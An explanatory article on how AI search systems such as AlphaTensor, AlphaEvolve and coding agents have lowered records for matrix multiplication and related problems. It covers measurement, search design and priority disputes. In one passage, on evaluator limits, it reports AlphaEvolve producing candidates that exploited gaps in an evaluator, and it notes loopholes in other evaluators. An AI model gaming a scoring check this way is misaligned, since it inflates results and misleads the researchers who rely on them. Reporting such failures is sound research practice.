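# How large are the improvements AI search has found in mature algorithmic problems, and what do they show about how much is left?

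## What does it mean to improve a mature algorithm, and how is the gain measured?

An algorithm is a step-by-step method that solves every case of a computational problem, such as sorting a list or multiplying two tables of numbers. Some of these problems are *mature*, meaning that specialists have worked on them for decades and the best known result rarely changes. The *record* is the best result known at a given date, whether or not a better one is possible.

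Since 2022 AI systems have broken a fair number of these records. They use *AI search*, in which a learned model proposes candidates, an automatic test scores them, and the cycle repeats many times. Most of the gains are small. The school method for multiplying a 4×5 table of numbers by a 5×5 one takes 100 multiplications. People had cut that to 80 before Google DeepMind (2022) announced that its system AlphaTensor had found a method that takes 76. For two 4×4 tables with complex entries, the record had stood at 49 multiplications for 56 years. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that a later system from the same company had reduced it to 48, a saving of 2%.

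Software that can test candidates around the clock found an improvement that experts had missed for half a century, but it saved only one multiplication in 49. This could mean that more improvements remain, since the old record had started to look like a limit and wasn't one, and there is no obvious reason why the first improvement should be the last. It could also mean that little is left, because if that much computation aimed directly at the record gained only 2%, the people who set the record had probably already found most of the possible savings.

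This ambiguity predates AI search. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, traced families of algorithms over the decades and found that 34% of the families then known improved during the 1970s, with lower rates later. They could not say why progress slowed. Some algorithms may already have been as good as theory allows, or researchers may have already made the easy discoveries. To find out, Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, collected proofs of how good an algorithm could possibly be for the same families. A few problems still had large gaps between the best known algorithm and the proven limit. But for 64% of the surveyed algorithms, according to *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025), the best known method already matches that limit. This is weaker evidence of near exhaustion than it seems, because the comparison ignores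 constant factors, so a method can match the limit while doing three times the necessary work.

### Costs, bounds and headroom

An algorithm's efficiency depends on which resource is measured. Researchers who want results that hold on any computer count operations, such as multiplications or comparisons, while engineers time the program. A method with fewer operations can still run more slowly, because a processor may take longer to fetch a number from memory than to multiply it, and the method may need its data in an order that slows fetching.

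A result can also be fixed-size or asymptotic. A *fixed-size* result applies to only one size of input, such as 4×4 tables. An *asymptotic* result describes how the amount of computation grows as the input gets larger without limit, ignoring constant factors. In matrix multiplication, these two kinds of result belong to separate subfields, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* explains, and a success in one need not help the other.

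A known method gives an *upper bound* on the computation a problem requires. A proof that no possible method can use less than some amount gives a *lower bound*. For constructions where bigger is better, such as the largest set of points that obeys some rule, a known example instead gives the lower bound, and a proof that none can exceed some size gives the upper bound.

*Headroom* is the gap between the record and the best possible result, and it is usually unknown. If the record is 100 operations and the lower bound is 96, the headroom is between 0 and 4 operations. Narrowing that range requires an algorithm that uses fewer operations or a proof of a higher lower bound.

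### Strassen's seven products

Many of the cases with clear numbers come from matrix multiplication, so a small example is useful here. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry of the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B. For 2×2 matrices, the top left entry is A11·B11 + A12·B21. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications and one addition, so the whole product takes eight multiplications and four additions.

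In 1968 Volker Strassen set out to prove that nobody could do better, and he began with the 2×2 case because he expected the general proof to be hard. *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* (2016) describes the outcome as a "spectacular failure", since seven products turned out to be enough. *Group-theoretic Methods for Bounding the Exponent of Matrix Multiplication* (2007) writes them like this:

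```
P1 = (A11 + A22)(B11 + B22)
P2 = (A21 + A22) B11
P3 = A11 (B12 − B22)
P4 = (−A11 + A21)(B11 + B12)
P5 = (A11 + A12) B22
P6 = A22 (−B11 + B21)
P7 = (A12 − A22)(B21 + B22)

top left     = P1 + P6 − P5 + P7
top right    = P3 + P5
bottom left  = P2 + P6
bottom right = P1 − P2 + P3 + P4
```

The top right entry is the easiest to check. P3 + P5 expands to A11·B12 − A11·B22 + A11·B22 + A12·B22, and the middle terms cancel to leave the correct answer, A11·B12 + A12·B22. Saving one multiplication requires 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4. When the entries are single numbers, this is much worse, because it takes 25 operations instead of 12.

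The trade becomes worthwhile when the entries are themselves matrices. If we cut each large matrix into four square blocks and put the blocks where the numbers stood, the formulas still hold, because every product keeps the part from A on the left and the part from B on the right. Formulas that relied on swapping factors would fail, since XY and YX generally differ for matrices.

Adding two m×m blocks takes m² operations, while multiplying them the standard way takes 2m³ − m². For 16×16 matrices split into 8×8 blocks, Strassen's algorithm saves 960 operations by skipping one block multiplication and adds 896 through 14 extra block additions, so it already uses fewer operations at this size. On real processors, it typically becomes faster only when the matrices have some hundreds of rows.

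A *scheme* is a reusable recipe of this kind for one *format*, where the format ⟨m,n,p⟩ is the task of multiplying an m×n matrix by an n×p matrix. Novikov and colleagues point out that recipes for 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications existed before theirs, but nobody can apply those recipes recursively to larger matrices, so they do not count as schemes.

Every scheme has the same form, which Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets out as a sum:

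AB = L₁(A)·R₁(B)·P₁ + L₂(A)·R₂(B)·P₂ + … + Lᵣ(A)·Rᵣ(B)·Pᵣ

Each L is a weighted sum of entries of A, each R is a weighted sum of entries of B, and each P here is a matrix of weights that determines how much of the resulting product is added to each entry of the answer. The number of terms, r, is the number of multiplications. The *rank* of a format is the smallest r for which a scheme exists, so any known scheme gives an upper bound on the rank. Soon after Strassen's discovery, Shmuel Winograd proved that no scheme for 2×2 matrices can use only six multiplications, so the rank is exactly 7 and no further reduction is possible.

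Rank depends on the *field*, the number system that the entries and weights come from. The complex numbers and the rationals (ordinary fractions) are both fields. The smallest field, F2, contains only 0 and 1, and in it 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are therefore the same in F2, and terms cancel that would not cancel among ordinary numbers. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presented AlphaTensor's scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. The scheme depends on such cancellations and fails for fractions. Schemes with 48 multiplications exist over the complex and the rational numbers. The records for 4×4 multiplication therefore differ between fields, and it is a mistake to quote the 47 as if it had beaten the 48.

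The known limits on improvement also depend on the field. The best known algorithm for 3×3 matrices uses 23 multiplications, both over F2 and over the rationals or the complex numbers. According to *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026), the rank over F2 is exactly 23, while over the rationals or the complex numbers it is only known to lie between 21 and 23. The record therefore can't be improved over F2, but it could still fall by up to two multiplications over the other fields.

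### From a fixed size to an exponent

A scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices with r multiplications can also be used on larger matrices. A 16×16 matrix can be divided into a 4×4 arrangement of 4×4 blocks. The scheme then uses r block products, each of which takes r multiplications, for a total of r². In general, multiplying matrices with n = 4ᵏ rows takes rᵏ multiplications. Since k = log₄ n, this is r raised to the power log₄ n, which equals n raised to the power log₄ r, so a smaller r lowers the exponent of n.

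Strassen's 2×2 scheme applied twice handles a 4×4 matrix with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, which is where the old record came from. Six levels of 4×4 blocks reach n = 4,096:

| Multiplications for 4×4 | Exponent (log₄ r) | Multiplications at n = 4,096 | Saving against 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (school method) | 3 | 68.7 billion | none |
| 49 | 2.807 | 13.8 billion | 0 |
| 48 | 2.792 | 12.2 billion | 11.6% |
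| 47 (F2 only) | 2.777 | 10.8 billion | 22.1% |

Each level that uses 48 multiplications instead of 49 leaves 48/49 of the total, so six levels leave about 88.4%. The saving grows from 2% at one level to about 12% at six, and it keeps growing with n. At the same size, Strassen's algorithm uses 80% fewer multiplications than the school method.

The table leaves out additions. Quanta Magazine (2021) quotes the computer scientist Chris Umans on why researchers do this: "Multiplications are everything." That is right for the exponent, because the number of additions per level changes only the constant factor. But the constant matters a good deal for matrices of practical size. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduces the 48-multiplication scheme to 204 additions and scalings per level, for a total of about 7.375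 times n to the power 2.7925 operations. Winograd's simpler version of Strassen's scheme takes about 6 times n to the power 2.8074. At n = 4,096, the newer scheme uses 12% fewer multiplications but about 9% more operations in total. It needs fewer total operations only when n is a little above a million or larger.

Dumas and colleagues reduce the algorithm's constant to 5.667 by changing the coordinates in which it works, and the same technique reduces the Strassen–Winograd constant to 5. With these constants, the crossover falls to roughly 4,500 rows, not counting the operations needed to convert into the new coordinates and back. All of these counts also assume that the recursion runs down to single numbers, whereas practical software switches to the school method once the blocks are small.

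Each exponent in the table belongs to a particular scheme, whereas the exponent of matrix multiplication itself, ω, is the smallest power that any family of methods can approach. Decades of work had brought the upper bound on ω to about 2.371 by 2024, with methods that are faster only on extremely large matrices. In November 2026 OpenAI released a preprint whose main theorem puts ω at exactly 9/4 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). OpenAI says it has formalized the result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A theorem about ω concerns the growth rate and implies very little about small matrices. The paper also gives a lower bound for individual sizes, n^(9/4)/2, but for 4×4 matrices this is only 12 multiplications, far below 48.

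### Three measures of a gain

"2% better" is thus an incomplete statement, and so is "12% better". Three measures cover most of what people mean.

*Percentage saved* is the reduction in the number of operations divided by the old record. Going from 49 operations to 48 saves 2.0%. The percentage is meaningful only when given with the input size and the operations counted, as the 12% example shows.

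*Share of the gap closed* is the same reduction divided by the distance from the old record to the best proven limit. It is a more direct measure of how much is left, but its accuracy depends on how close the proven limit is to the best achievable result.

*Gain in running time* is the time saved on a particular machine, as a share of the old time. Fawzi and colleagues treated it as a separate goal, rewarding AlphaTensor for using few multiplications in some experiments and for measured speed on specific hardware in others.

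An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose an image filter takes 200 operations, and a proof shows that no filter of its kind can use fewer than 190. A search finds a version that uses 192. This saves 4% of the operations and closes 80% of the gap to the proven limit, since it removes 8 of the 10 operations above it. But the new version jumps around in memory and takes 105 nanoseconds where the old one took 100, so it is 5% slower. Someone could truthfully call the gain marginal, the problem nearly finished, or the new version useless.

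If the proof were weaker and ruled out only filters with fewer than 40 operations, the gap would be 160 operations wide, and the share closed would drop from 80% to 5%, even though the program and its running time would be the same. The 152 operations still above the proven limit might be waste that a better search would remove, or they might be necessary work that no one has yet proved necessary. If a mathematician later proved that 192 is the minimum, the share would jump to 100% with no change to the code.

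## How do AI systems search for better algorithms?

When nobody has proved a tight lower bound, most of the evidence about how much improvement is left comes from what searches have and haven't found. A failed search is weak evidence that no better algorithm exists if the system could never have produced one or would have rejected it. So before treating the records as evidence, we need to know which algorithms each system could produce and how it judged them.

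Google DeepMind built the four best-known systems. AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaDev (2023) train a neural network to play a game whose moves build an algorithm. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) use language models to rewrite programs. All four depend on an *evaluator*, a program that checks and scores each candidate.

### AlphaTensor: clearing a table of numbers

Each AlphaTensor game starts from a three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, that describes the multiplication of two matrices, A and B. Its three axes list the entries of A, B and the answer. A cell holds a 1 if the product of its A and B entries is one of the terms added to make its answer entry, and a 0 if not. For 2×2 matrices, the table has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells and contains eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the school method.

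A move consists of three lists of weights, one for each direction of the table. Multiplying the lists together gives a table of the same shape, in which each cell is the product of three weights, one from each list. The game subtracts this table from the current one. The lists correspond to L, R and P in the formula for schemes, so each move is one multiplication. Once every cell is zero, the subtracted tables add up to the original, so the moves form a correct scheme.

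The school method clears a single 1 with each move, so it takes eight moves. Strassen's method takes seven, even though its first move increases the number of nonzero cells in the table from 8 to 12. That move uses the product (A11 + A22)(B11 + B22), which goes into the top left and bottom right entries of the answer, so it changes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. Two of those cells change from 1 to 0, and the other six change from 0 to −1. A player who always chose the move that cleared the most cells would not start this way, so a good player has to look ahead.

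Fawzi and colleagues gave AlphaTensor a reward of −1 for every move. If a game hit the move limit before it was finished, AlphaTensor received a further penalty based on how many moves would be enough to clear what remained. Looking ahead is hard because most of the interesting formats allow more than a trillion moves at each step, compared with a few hundred in chess or Go. The neural network therefore samples a few promising moves and estimates how many more moves each position will need. A tree search follows the sampled moves several steps ahead and picks one. The finished games become training data for the network.

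The researchers also trained the network on 5 million artificial puzzles. They made each one by choosing moves at random and adding up their tables, which gave a puzzle with a known solution. This is easy, whereas finding the moves that clear a given table is hard. Training on both artificial and real puzzles worked much better than training on either alone, even though the random tables have different properties from the real ones. The whole procedure used 1,600 game-playing processes and took about a week.

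Over ordinary numbers, every weight had to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction could make the system miss efficient algorithms. To loosen it, they ran games in about 100,000 randomly chosen coordinate systems, since a scheme with small weights in one can have larger weights in another. But they used only coordinate systems that keep whole-number weights whole, so the system still could not find schemes with fractions or complex numbers.

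This restriction mattered for 4×4 matrices. AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 schemes with 49 multiplications over ordinary numbers, but none with 48. Three years later, AlphaEvolve found a 48-multiplication scheme that uses complex numbers, so AlphaTensor could not have found it however long it ran. AlphaTensor's results could easily have been misread as a sign that 49 was the limit. Over F2 the restriction excludes nothing, because 0 and 1 are the only numbers available.

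### AlphaDev: one instruction at a time

AlphaDev uses the same kind of network and tree search to write short sorting routines. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues set up the task as a game in which each move adds one processor instruction to the end of the program. An instruction might copy a value from memory into a register (a storage slot inside the processor) or compare two registers. The network's input is the program so far, together with the contents of the registers and memory after running it on test data.

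The reward combines correctness and speed. To check correctness, the evaluator runs the program on test sequences and compares the results with the correctly sorted sequences. A routine for three items has so few possible input orders that the evaluator can test them all. Since the instructions only compare and move values, a program that passes all these tests will sort any three values correctly.

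Speed is harder to score. In programs without branches (points where the program can jump to different instructions), fewer instructions generally mean less time, so the evaluator can count them. In programs with branches, the count may not reflect speed, so the researchers measured running time on real machines. Measurement is slow and noisy, so they trained part of the network to predict running time and timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs AlphaDev generated.

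AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs on any task, and training took no more than two days. For comparison, the researchers ran a random-mutation search that examined as many as 31 trillion programs.

AlphaDev's permitted moves mostly determine which programs its search leaves out. It could use only some of the instructions that x86 processors offer. The researchers also added rules to shrink the search. For example, a program had to read memory locations in order, could read and write each location only once, and could not make two comparisons in a row. Most of these rules remove duplicates or programs that would not run. But the read-and-write rule also excludes programs that store an intermediate value in one of those locations and read it back later.

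AlphaDev's program for sorting three items has 17 instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues showed by brute-force enumeration that no shorter program exists, at least with the instructions they considered. The enumeration covered roughly 10³² programs and took more than three days, even with shortcuts. It is infeasible for four or more items, so for those sizes AlphaDev's failure to find a shorter program is strong evidence that none exists only if its search was thorough.

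### FunSearch: a short function inside a fixed program

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) introduced FunSearch, which replaces the game-playing network with a language model that writes code. Its best-known test was the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many lists of n digits as possible, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so that no three of the lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position.

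The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. This fixed part, the *skeleton*, goes through the lists from highest to lowest priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities.

FunSearch started from a function that gives every list the same priority. If ties go in dictionary order, the skeleton keeps exactly the lists that contain no 2, because any list with a 2 completes a forbidden triple with two earlier ones. For eight digits, that is 2⁸ = 256 lists. With the best function FunSearch found, the same skeleton keeps 512.

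To get from one to the other, FunSearch repeats a simple loop:

1. It picks two earlier priority functions, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts them in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the heading of a third function with nothing under it.
3. The language model writes the missing function.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function. It discards the function if the program crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set, and otherwise stores it with its score.

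The functions in the collection can all end up as variations on the same mediocre idea, so FunSearch keeps several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours it deletes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. A typical set-up had 15 processes running the language model and 150 running the evaluator. The published results took around a million samples from the model.

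Even so, only 4 of 140 runs found the set of 512. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 75% chance of missing it. On a related problem, though, every run beat the old record. The system's chance of finding an improvement can therefore vary widely between problems, and there is no obvious way to tell in advance how high it will be.

The FunSearch paper says that a fixed skeleton may limit what the system can discover, but reports that it improves results overall because the model doesn't have to rewrite parts that people already know how to write. For cap sets, the skeleton excludes nothing, since a priority function could reproduce any cap set by ranking its members first. But if the set has no pattern, the function would have to list the members one by one, and FunSearch typically handles functions of 10 to 20 lines.

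In practice, FunSearch looks for sets with a short description. Its developers consider this a strength because good solutions are often highly structured. One of its programs produces a set of 237,984 lists in a few lines of code, far more than a search could handle one by one. But FunSearch is badly suited to finding the best possible set if that set is irregular.

### AlphaEvolve: whole programs, including other searches

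AlphaEvolve removes most of FunSearch's restrictions on length and form. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | one function | an entire file |
| Length of that code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
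| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Size of language model | small, with no benefit from larger ones | benefits from the strongest available |
| Contents of the prompt | earlier solutions only | earlier solutions, background material and feedback |
| Scores it can optimise | one | several at once |

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores programs. In each round, AlphaEvolve draws a program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model replies with edits, each specifying a passage to find and its replacement. The evaluator runs the edited program, usually on easy tests first and on harder ones only if the early results are promising. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one for volume and a stronger one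 for occasional better ideas. Because AlphaEvolve needs comparatively few samples, it can use around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate.

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for schemes, rather than writing the schemes itself. It started from a standard numerical optimiser, which fills a scheme's weights with random numbers, then repeatedly measures how far the result is from the target table and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. If the error reaches zero, the numbers form a scheme. But the optimiser can also get stuck, or settle on decimals that only approximate a scheme.

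The language models changed how the optimiser chose its starting numbers, how it measured the error and how it took each step. In the example that Novikov and colleagues print, this took 15 successive edits. Some added random noise to help the optimiser escape dead ends. Others penalised weights that were far from a whole or half number, or weights that grew too large.

The evaluator scored an edited optimiser by running it on several formats from many random starting points. It recorded the lowest number of multiplications reached and the share of starting points that reached it. The share is useful because most edits don't set a record. If two optimisers both get down to 49 multiplications, the one that gets there more often is probably the better basis for further edits.

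The evaluator also rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number to make sure a scheme was exact. AlphaEvolve could therefore find schemes with halves and complex numbers, which AlphaTensor could not. A scheme that needed thirds would still have failed the test unless a change of coordinates removed them.

AlphaEvolve has since worked on many other problems in the same indirect way, which Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues call its search mode in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Each candidate is a search program that gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. Calls to a language model are slow and expensive, but a single call can produce a program that searches through millions of constructions using little compute. The system therefore tries far more constructions than "thousands of samples" suggests.

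The search programs tend to be hard to interpret, and each produces a construction for only one size. Georgiev and colleagues also used a *generalizer mode*, in which the program has to produce a good construction for every size and the evaluator tests it on a range of sizes. This is harder, but success can reveal a pattern that mathematicians can try to prove.

### What an evaluator can miss

All these systems work only on problems whose solutions a machine can score. Novikov and colleagues name this as AlphaEvolve's main limitation, since it excludes problems that require laboratory experiments or human judgement.

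The score also has to rank failed attempts by how close they are to success. The FunSearch paper gives proofs as an example of what falls outside the method's scope, because it is unclear how to score an incomplete one. Smoother scores can help even when a simple count is available. Georgiev and colleagues, for example, tried to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the cylinders that touch would have given a near miss the same score as an arrangement that was far off. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster.

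An evaluator can also reward the wrong thing. In some of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checked it only at selected points, and AlphaEvolve produced candidates that exploited the gaps. Such errors make a search look more successful than it was. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, found similar loopholes in several evaluators from earlier studies. On one signal-processing task, their own system scored 0.93 with the original evaluator and 0.79 after they corrected it.

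Even a perfect evaluator can test only the candidates it receives. It can confirm that a scheme with 48 multiplications works, but failed candidates, however many, don't prove that 47 is impossible. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applied AlphaEvolve to three problems, explicitly divides the work between the system, which explores constructions that a program can check, and mathematicians, who design a score that reflects the real question and prove any general result.

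Georgiev and colleagues suggest that researchers might one day label problems that resist AlphaEvolve as "AlphaEvolve-hard", as a rough measure of difficulty. One of their own experiments, on Nikodym sets, is a good reason for caution. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. In a q × q grid, where q is the square of a prime, a known construction leaves out about q^(3/2) points.

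Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out on the order of q log q points. The best known sets leave out on the order of q^(3/2), which is roughly ten times as many for q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors. The researchers then reran the experiment and told the system that leaving out q^(3/2) points was possible, without saying how. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched the known result.

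So the first run had stopped well short of what the system could do. On an open problem, nobody can give this hint, because nobody knows what is possible. An unsuccessful run there could mean that the record is already optimal or that the system stopped short, as it did in the first Nikodym run, and the output alone doesn't show which.

### Agents that plan their own search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve follow a fixed loop that uses a rule written in advance to select which earlier programs go into each prompt. In several systems from 2026, a coding agent makes that selection instead. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run programs and choose its next step.

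In AgentDiscover, the agent begins by querying a database of all the ideas and candidates tried so far. It writes its own tools, runs experiments, and decides when to submit a candidate. A separate server scores the candidate so that the agent cannot tamper with the evaluator. When the agent stalls, or its context becomes too expensive to keep rereading, it records what it has learned and stops. A new agent then takes over with an empty context and the same database. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared AgentDiscover with three fixed or partly adaptive loops and one other agent system, all using the same language model. AgentDiscover scored best or tied for best on all eleven tasks.

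When a run had gone more than five candidates without progress, restarting it raised the chance of a further improvement. In one run, every improvement came directly after a restart. At least some of the stalls therefore happened because the agent kept building on its earlier reasoning, so a failed search does not necessarily mean that no improvements are left.

Agents still need a numerical score, and they do not always outperform fixed loops. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on scheduling, routing and industrial planning problems. The agents chose which parts of a program to change, and they matched or beat the fixed-loop systems in most comparisons, but one fixed-loop system did better on a scheduling problem with the same model.

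The agents' results depended heavily on the starting point. When they wrote a program for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) from scratch, it performed far worse than the best expert-written software. When they started from EAX, a mature program for the same problem, they improved it, but by no more than Lv and colleagues achieved with a simple parameter change.

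## How much did AI search save in multiplying small matrices?

AlphaTensor's two headline results cut the number of multiplications from 49 to 47 for 4×4 matrices over F2, a saving of 4%, and from 80 to 76 for ⟨4,5,5⟩, a saving of 5%. Fawzi and colleagues trained a single network on every format with sides up to 5. The network also rediscovered, without copying any known scheme, Strassen's seven products for 2×2 matrices and the 23-multiplication scheme for 3×3 matrices that Laderman published in 1976.

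The same paper reports new records for more than 70 larger formats, with sides up to 12, but this count overstates the achievement. Fawzi and colleagues got these records by combining small schemes, so one discovery in a small format improves many larger ones. To multiply an 8×10 matrix by a 10×10 one, for instance, we can apply Strassen's seven products to blocks of size 4×5 and 5×5. This takes 7 × 80 = 560 multiplications with the old scheme for the blocks and 7 × 76 = 532 with AlphaTensor's.

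AlphaTensor's largest saving came on a different problem, multiplying a skew-symmetric matrix by a list of numbers. In a skew-symmetric matrix, each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. Earlier methods took about n² multiplications for an n×n matrix. AlphaTensor's solutions for small n followed a pattern, which Fawzi and colleagues extended to every n. Their algorithm takes (n−1)(n+2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as before.

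A saving of this size can come from using one product in two rows. For each pair of rows i and j, we compute the product w = aᵢⱼ(bⱼ − bᵢ). Row i needs aᵢⱼbⱼ, which equals w + aᵢⱼbᵢ, and row j needs aⱼᵢbᵢ, which equals w + aⱼᵢbⱼ. The leftover terms in row i add up to bᵢ times the sum of that row's entries, which takes one more multiplication per row. The last row doesn't need this multiplication, because the leftover terms from all the rows and the w's add up to zero, so we can find its leftover total by subtraction. For n = 10, this makes 45 + 9 = 54 multiplications, compared with 90 if we multiply each nonzero entry separately.

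Fawzi and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this growth rate. So a single search, with some human help at the end, took the record from about twice the minimum to about the minimum. But this problem is much narrower than matrix multiplication, and presumably few people had worked on it, so the result is better evidence about neglected problems than about mature ones.

### AlphaEvolve's fourteen formats

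In 2025, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known multiplication count for 14 matrix formats. The counts below come from Novikov and colleagues, except those for the school method, which are the product of the format's three dimensions.

| Format | School method | Old record | AlphaEvolve | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨3,4,7⟩ | 84 | 66 | 63 | 4.5% |
| ⟨3,4,6⟩ | 72 | 56 | 54 | 3.6% |
| ⟨4,5,6⟩ | 120 | 93 | 90 | 3.2% |
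| ⟨2,4,5⟩ | 40 | 33 | 32 | 3.0% |
| ⟨3,5,6⟩ | 90 | 70 | 68 | 2.9% |
| ⟨3,5,7⟩ | 105 | 82 | 80 | 2.4% |
| ⟨4,4,7⟩ | 112 | 87 | 85 | 2.3% |
| ⟨2,4,7⟩ | 56 | 46 | 45 | 2.2% |
| ⟨2,5,6⟩ | 60 | 48 | 47 | 2.1% |
| ⟨4,4,4⟩ | 64 | 49 | 48 | 2.0% |
| ⟨4,4,8⟩ | 128 | 98 | 96 | 2.0% |
| ⟨2,4,8⟩ | 64 | 52 | 51 | 1.9% |
| ⟨4,4,5⟩ | 80 | 62 | 61 | 1.6% |
| ⟨3,4,8⟩ | 96 | 75 | 74 | 1.3% |

The median saving is 2.2%, and seven of the 14 improvements save only one multiplication. Across all 14 cases, the school method takes 1,171 multiplications in total. Earlier work had removed 254 of these, and AlphaEvolve removed another 23, or about 8% of the total saving.

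One of the 14 improvements follows directly from another. To multiply a 4×4 matrix by a 4×8 one, we can split the second matrix into two 4×4 halves and multiply each separately. Reducing the 4×4 record from 49 multiplications to 48 therefore reduces the ⟨4,4,8⟩ record from 98 to 96.

Novikov and colleagues list two more formats in which AlphaEvolve only matched the record. The record for ⟨3,3,3⟩ stayed at Laderman's 23 multiplications, and the record for ⟨5,5,5⟩ stayed at 93, which a flip-graph search (a random walk from scheme to scheme) had already reached. AlphaEvolve at least matched the best known result for every format with sides up to 5. For some formats, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

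### Had someone already reached 48?

The 4×4 result attracted the most attention, partly because the number 49 had stood for so long. One objection was that Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. This is true, and the method is simple enough to check. Each entry of the answer combines a row x of the first matrix with a column y of the second, and Winograd rewrote that combination as follows:

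```
x1·y1 + x2·y2 + x3·y3 + x4·y4
    = (x1 + y2)(x2 + y1) + (x3 + y4)(x4 + y3)
      − (x1·x2 + x3·x4) − (y1·y2 + y3·y4)
```

The right side has six multiplications and the left side has four, but the third bracketed term involves only the row and the fourth involves only the column, so a program can compute each term once per row or column and reuse it. The four rows and four columns take two multiplications each, which makes 16. The 16 entries of the answer need two more each, which adds 32, for a total of 48.

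Winograd's method doesn't count as a scheme because its identity fails when the entries are matrix blocks instead of numbers. Expanding the first product, (x1 + y2)(x2 + y1), gives a term y2·x2, where the answer needs x2·y2. These are equal for numbers but generally not for blocks.

For larger matrices, Winograd's identity still works on the individual numbers and takes n³/2 + n² multiplications. A recursive 48-multiplication scheme ties with it at n = 4, where both take 48, and at n = 16, where both take 2,304. At n = 64 the recursive scheme takes 110,592 multiplications and Winograd's method takes 135,168. At n = 4,096 the recursive scheme takes 12.2 billion and Winograd's method takes 34.4 billion. The objection is right about 4×4 tables of numbers, but it doesn't apply to the claim by Novikov and colleagues, which was about recursive schemes.

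A more serious problem for their claim to priority is that Kaporin, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, had already used conventional numerical methods to find a scheme with 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices about a year before AlphaEvolve. *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* (Kaporin, 2024) reports that scheme and one with 32 multiplications for ⟨2,4,5⟩. AlphaEvolve's table lists both numbers as improvements on older records.

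Kaporin treated the search as a system of equations. The weights of a scheme must satisfy one equation for each cell of the table that describes the format, and for 4×4 matrices this table has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. A scheme with 48 multiplications has 48 weights for each multiplication, or 2,304 unknowns. Kaporin assumed that the scheme had certain symmetries, which reduced the number of unknowns and equations several times over. A least-squares solver then adjusted the remaining unknowns to bring the total squared error as close to zero as possible. A companion paper, *Finding Complex-Valued Solutions to the Brent Equations*, describes a purpose-built solver that needs no derivatives.

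The solution was numerical, and the verification that Kaporin cites is for a scheme "exact up to the floating point tolerance". A tiny error is strong evidence of an exact scheme but not proof, because for some tables of this kind, weights can come as close as we like to solving the equations even though no exact solution exists. In those cases, the weights grow without limit as the error shrinks. AlphaEvolve's evaluator accepted only weights that solved the equations exactly.

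Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, attribute the 48 to AlphaEvolve but say in a footnote that Kaporin had announced a similar result earlier. On the published evidence, Kaporin probably reached 48 first, and AlphaEvolve was the first to produce weights that anyone could check exactly. Later work on removing the complex numbers showed that the two schemes are different.

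### Removing the complex numbers

AlphaEvolve's scheme uses the imaginary number i. This adds no work when the matrices already contain complex numbers, but most matrices in practice contain real numbers. According to *The 2M Multiplication Algorithm for Complex Matrices*, multiplying two complex matrices usually takes four real matrix multiplications of the same size, or three with a well-known trick. For real matrices, the scheme's 48 complex products could therefore require as many as 3 × 48 = 144 real ones, more than twice the 64 of the school method.

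In June 2025, a month after Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed the complex numbers by changing coordinates. Take any three invertible 4×4 matrices X, Y and Z. Then

(XAY⁻¹)(YBZ⁻¹) = X(AB)Z⁻¹

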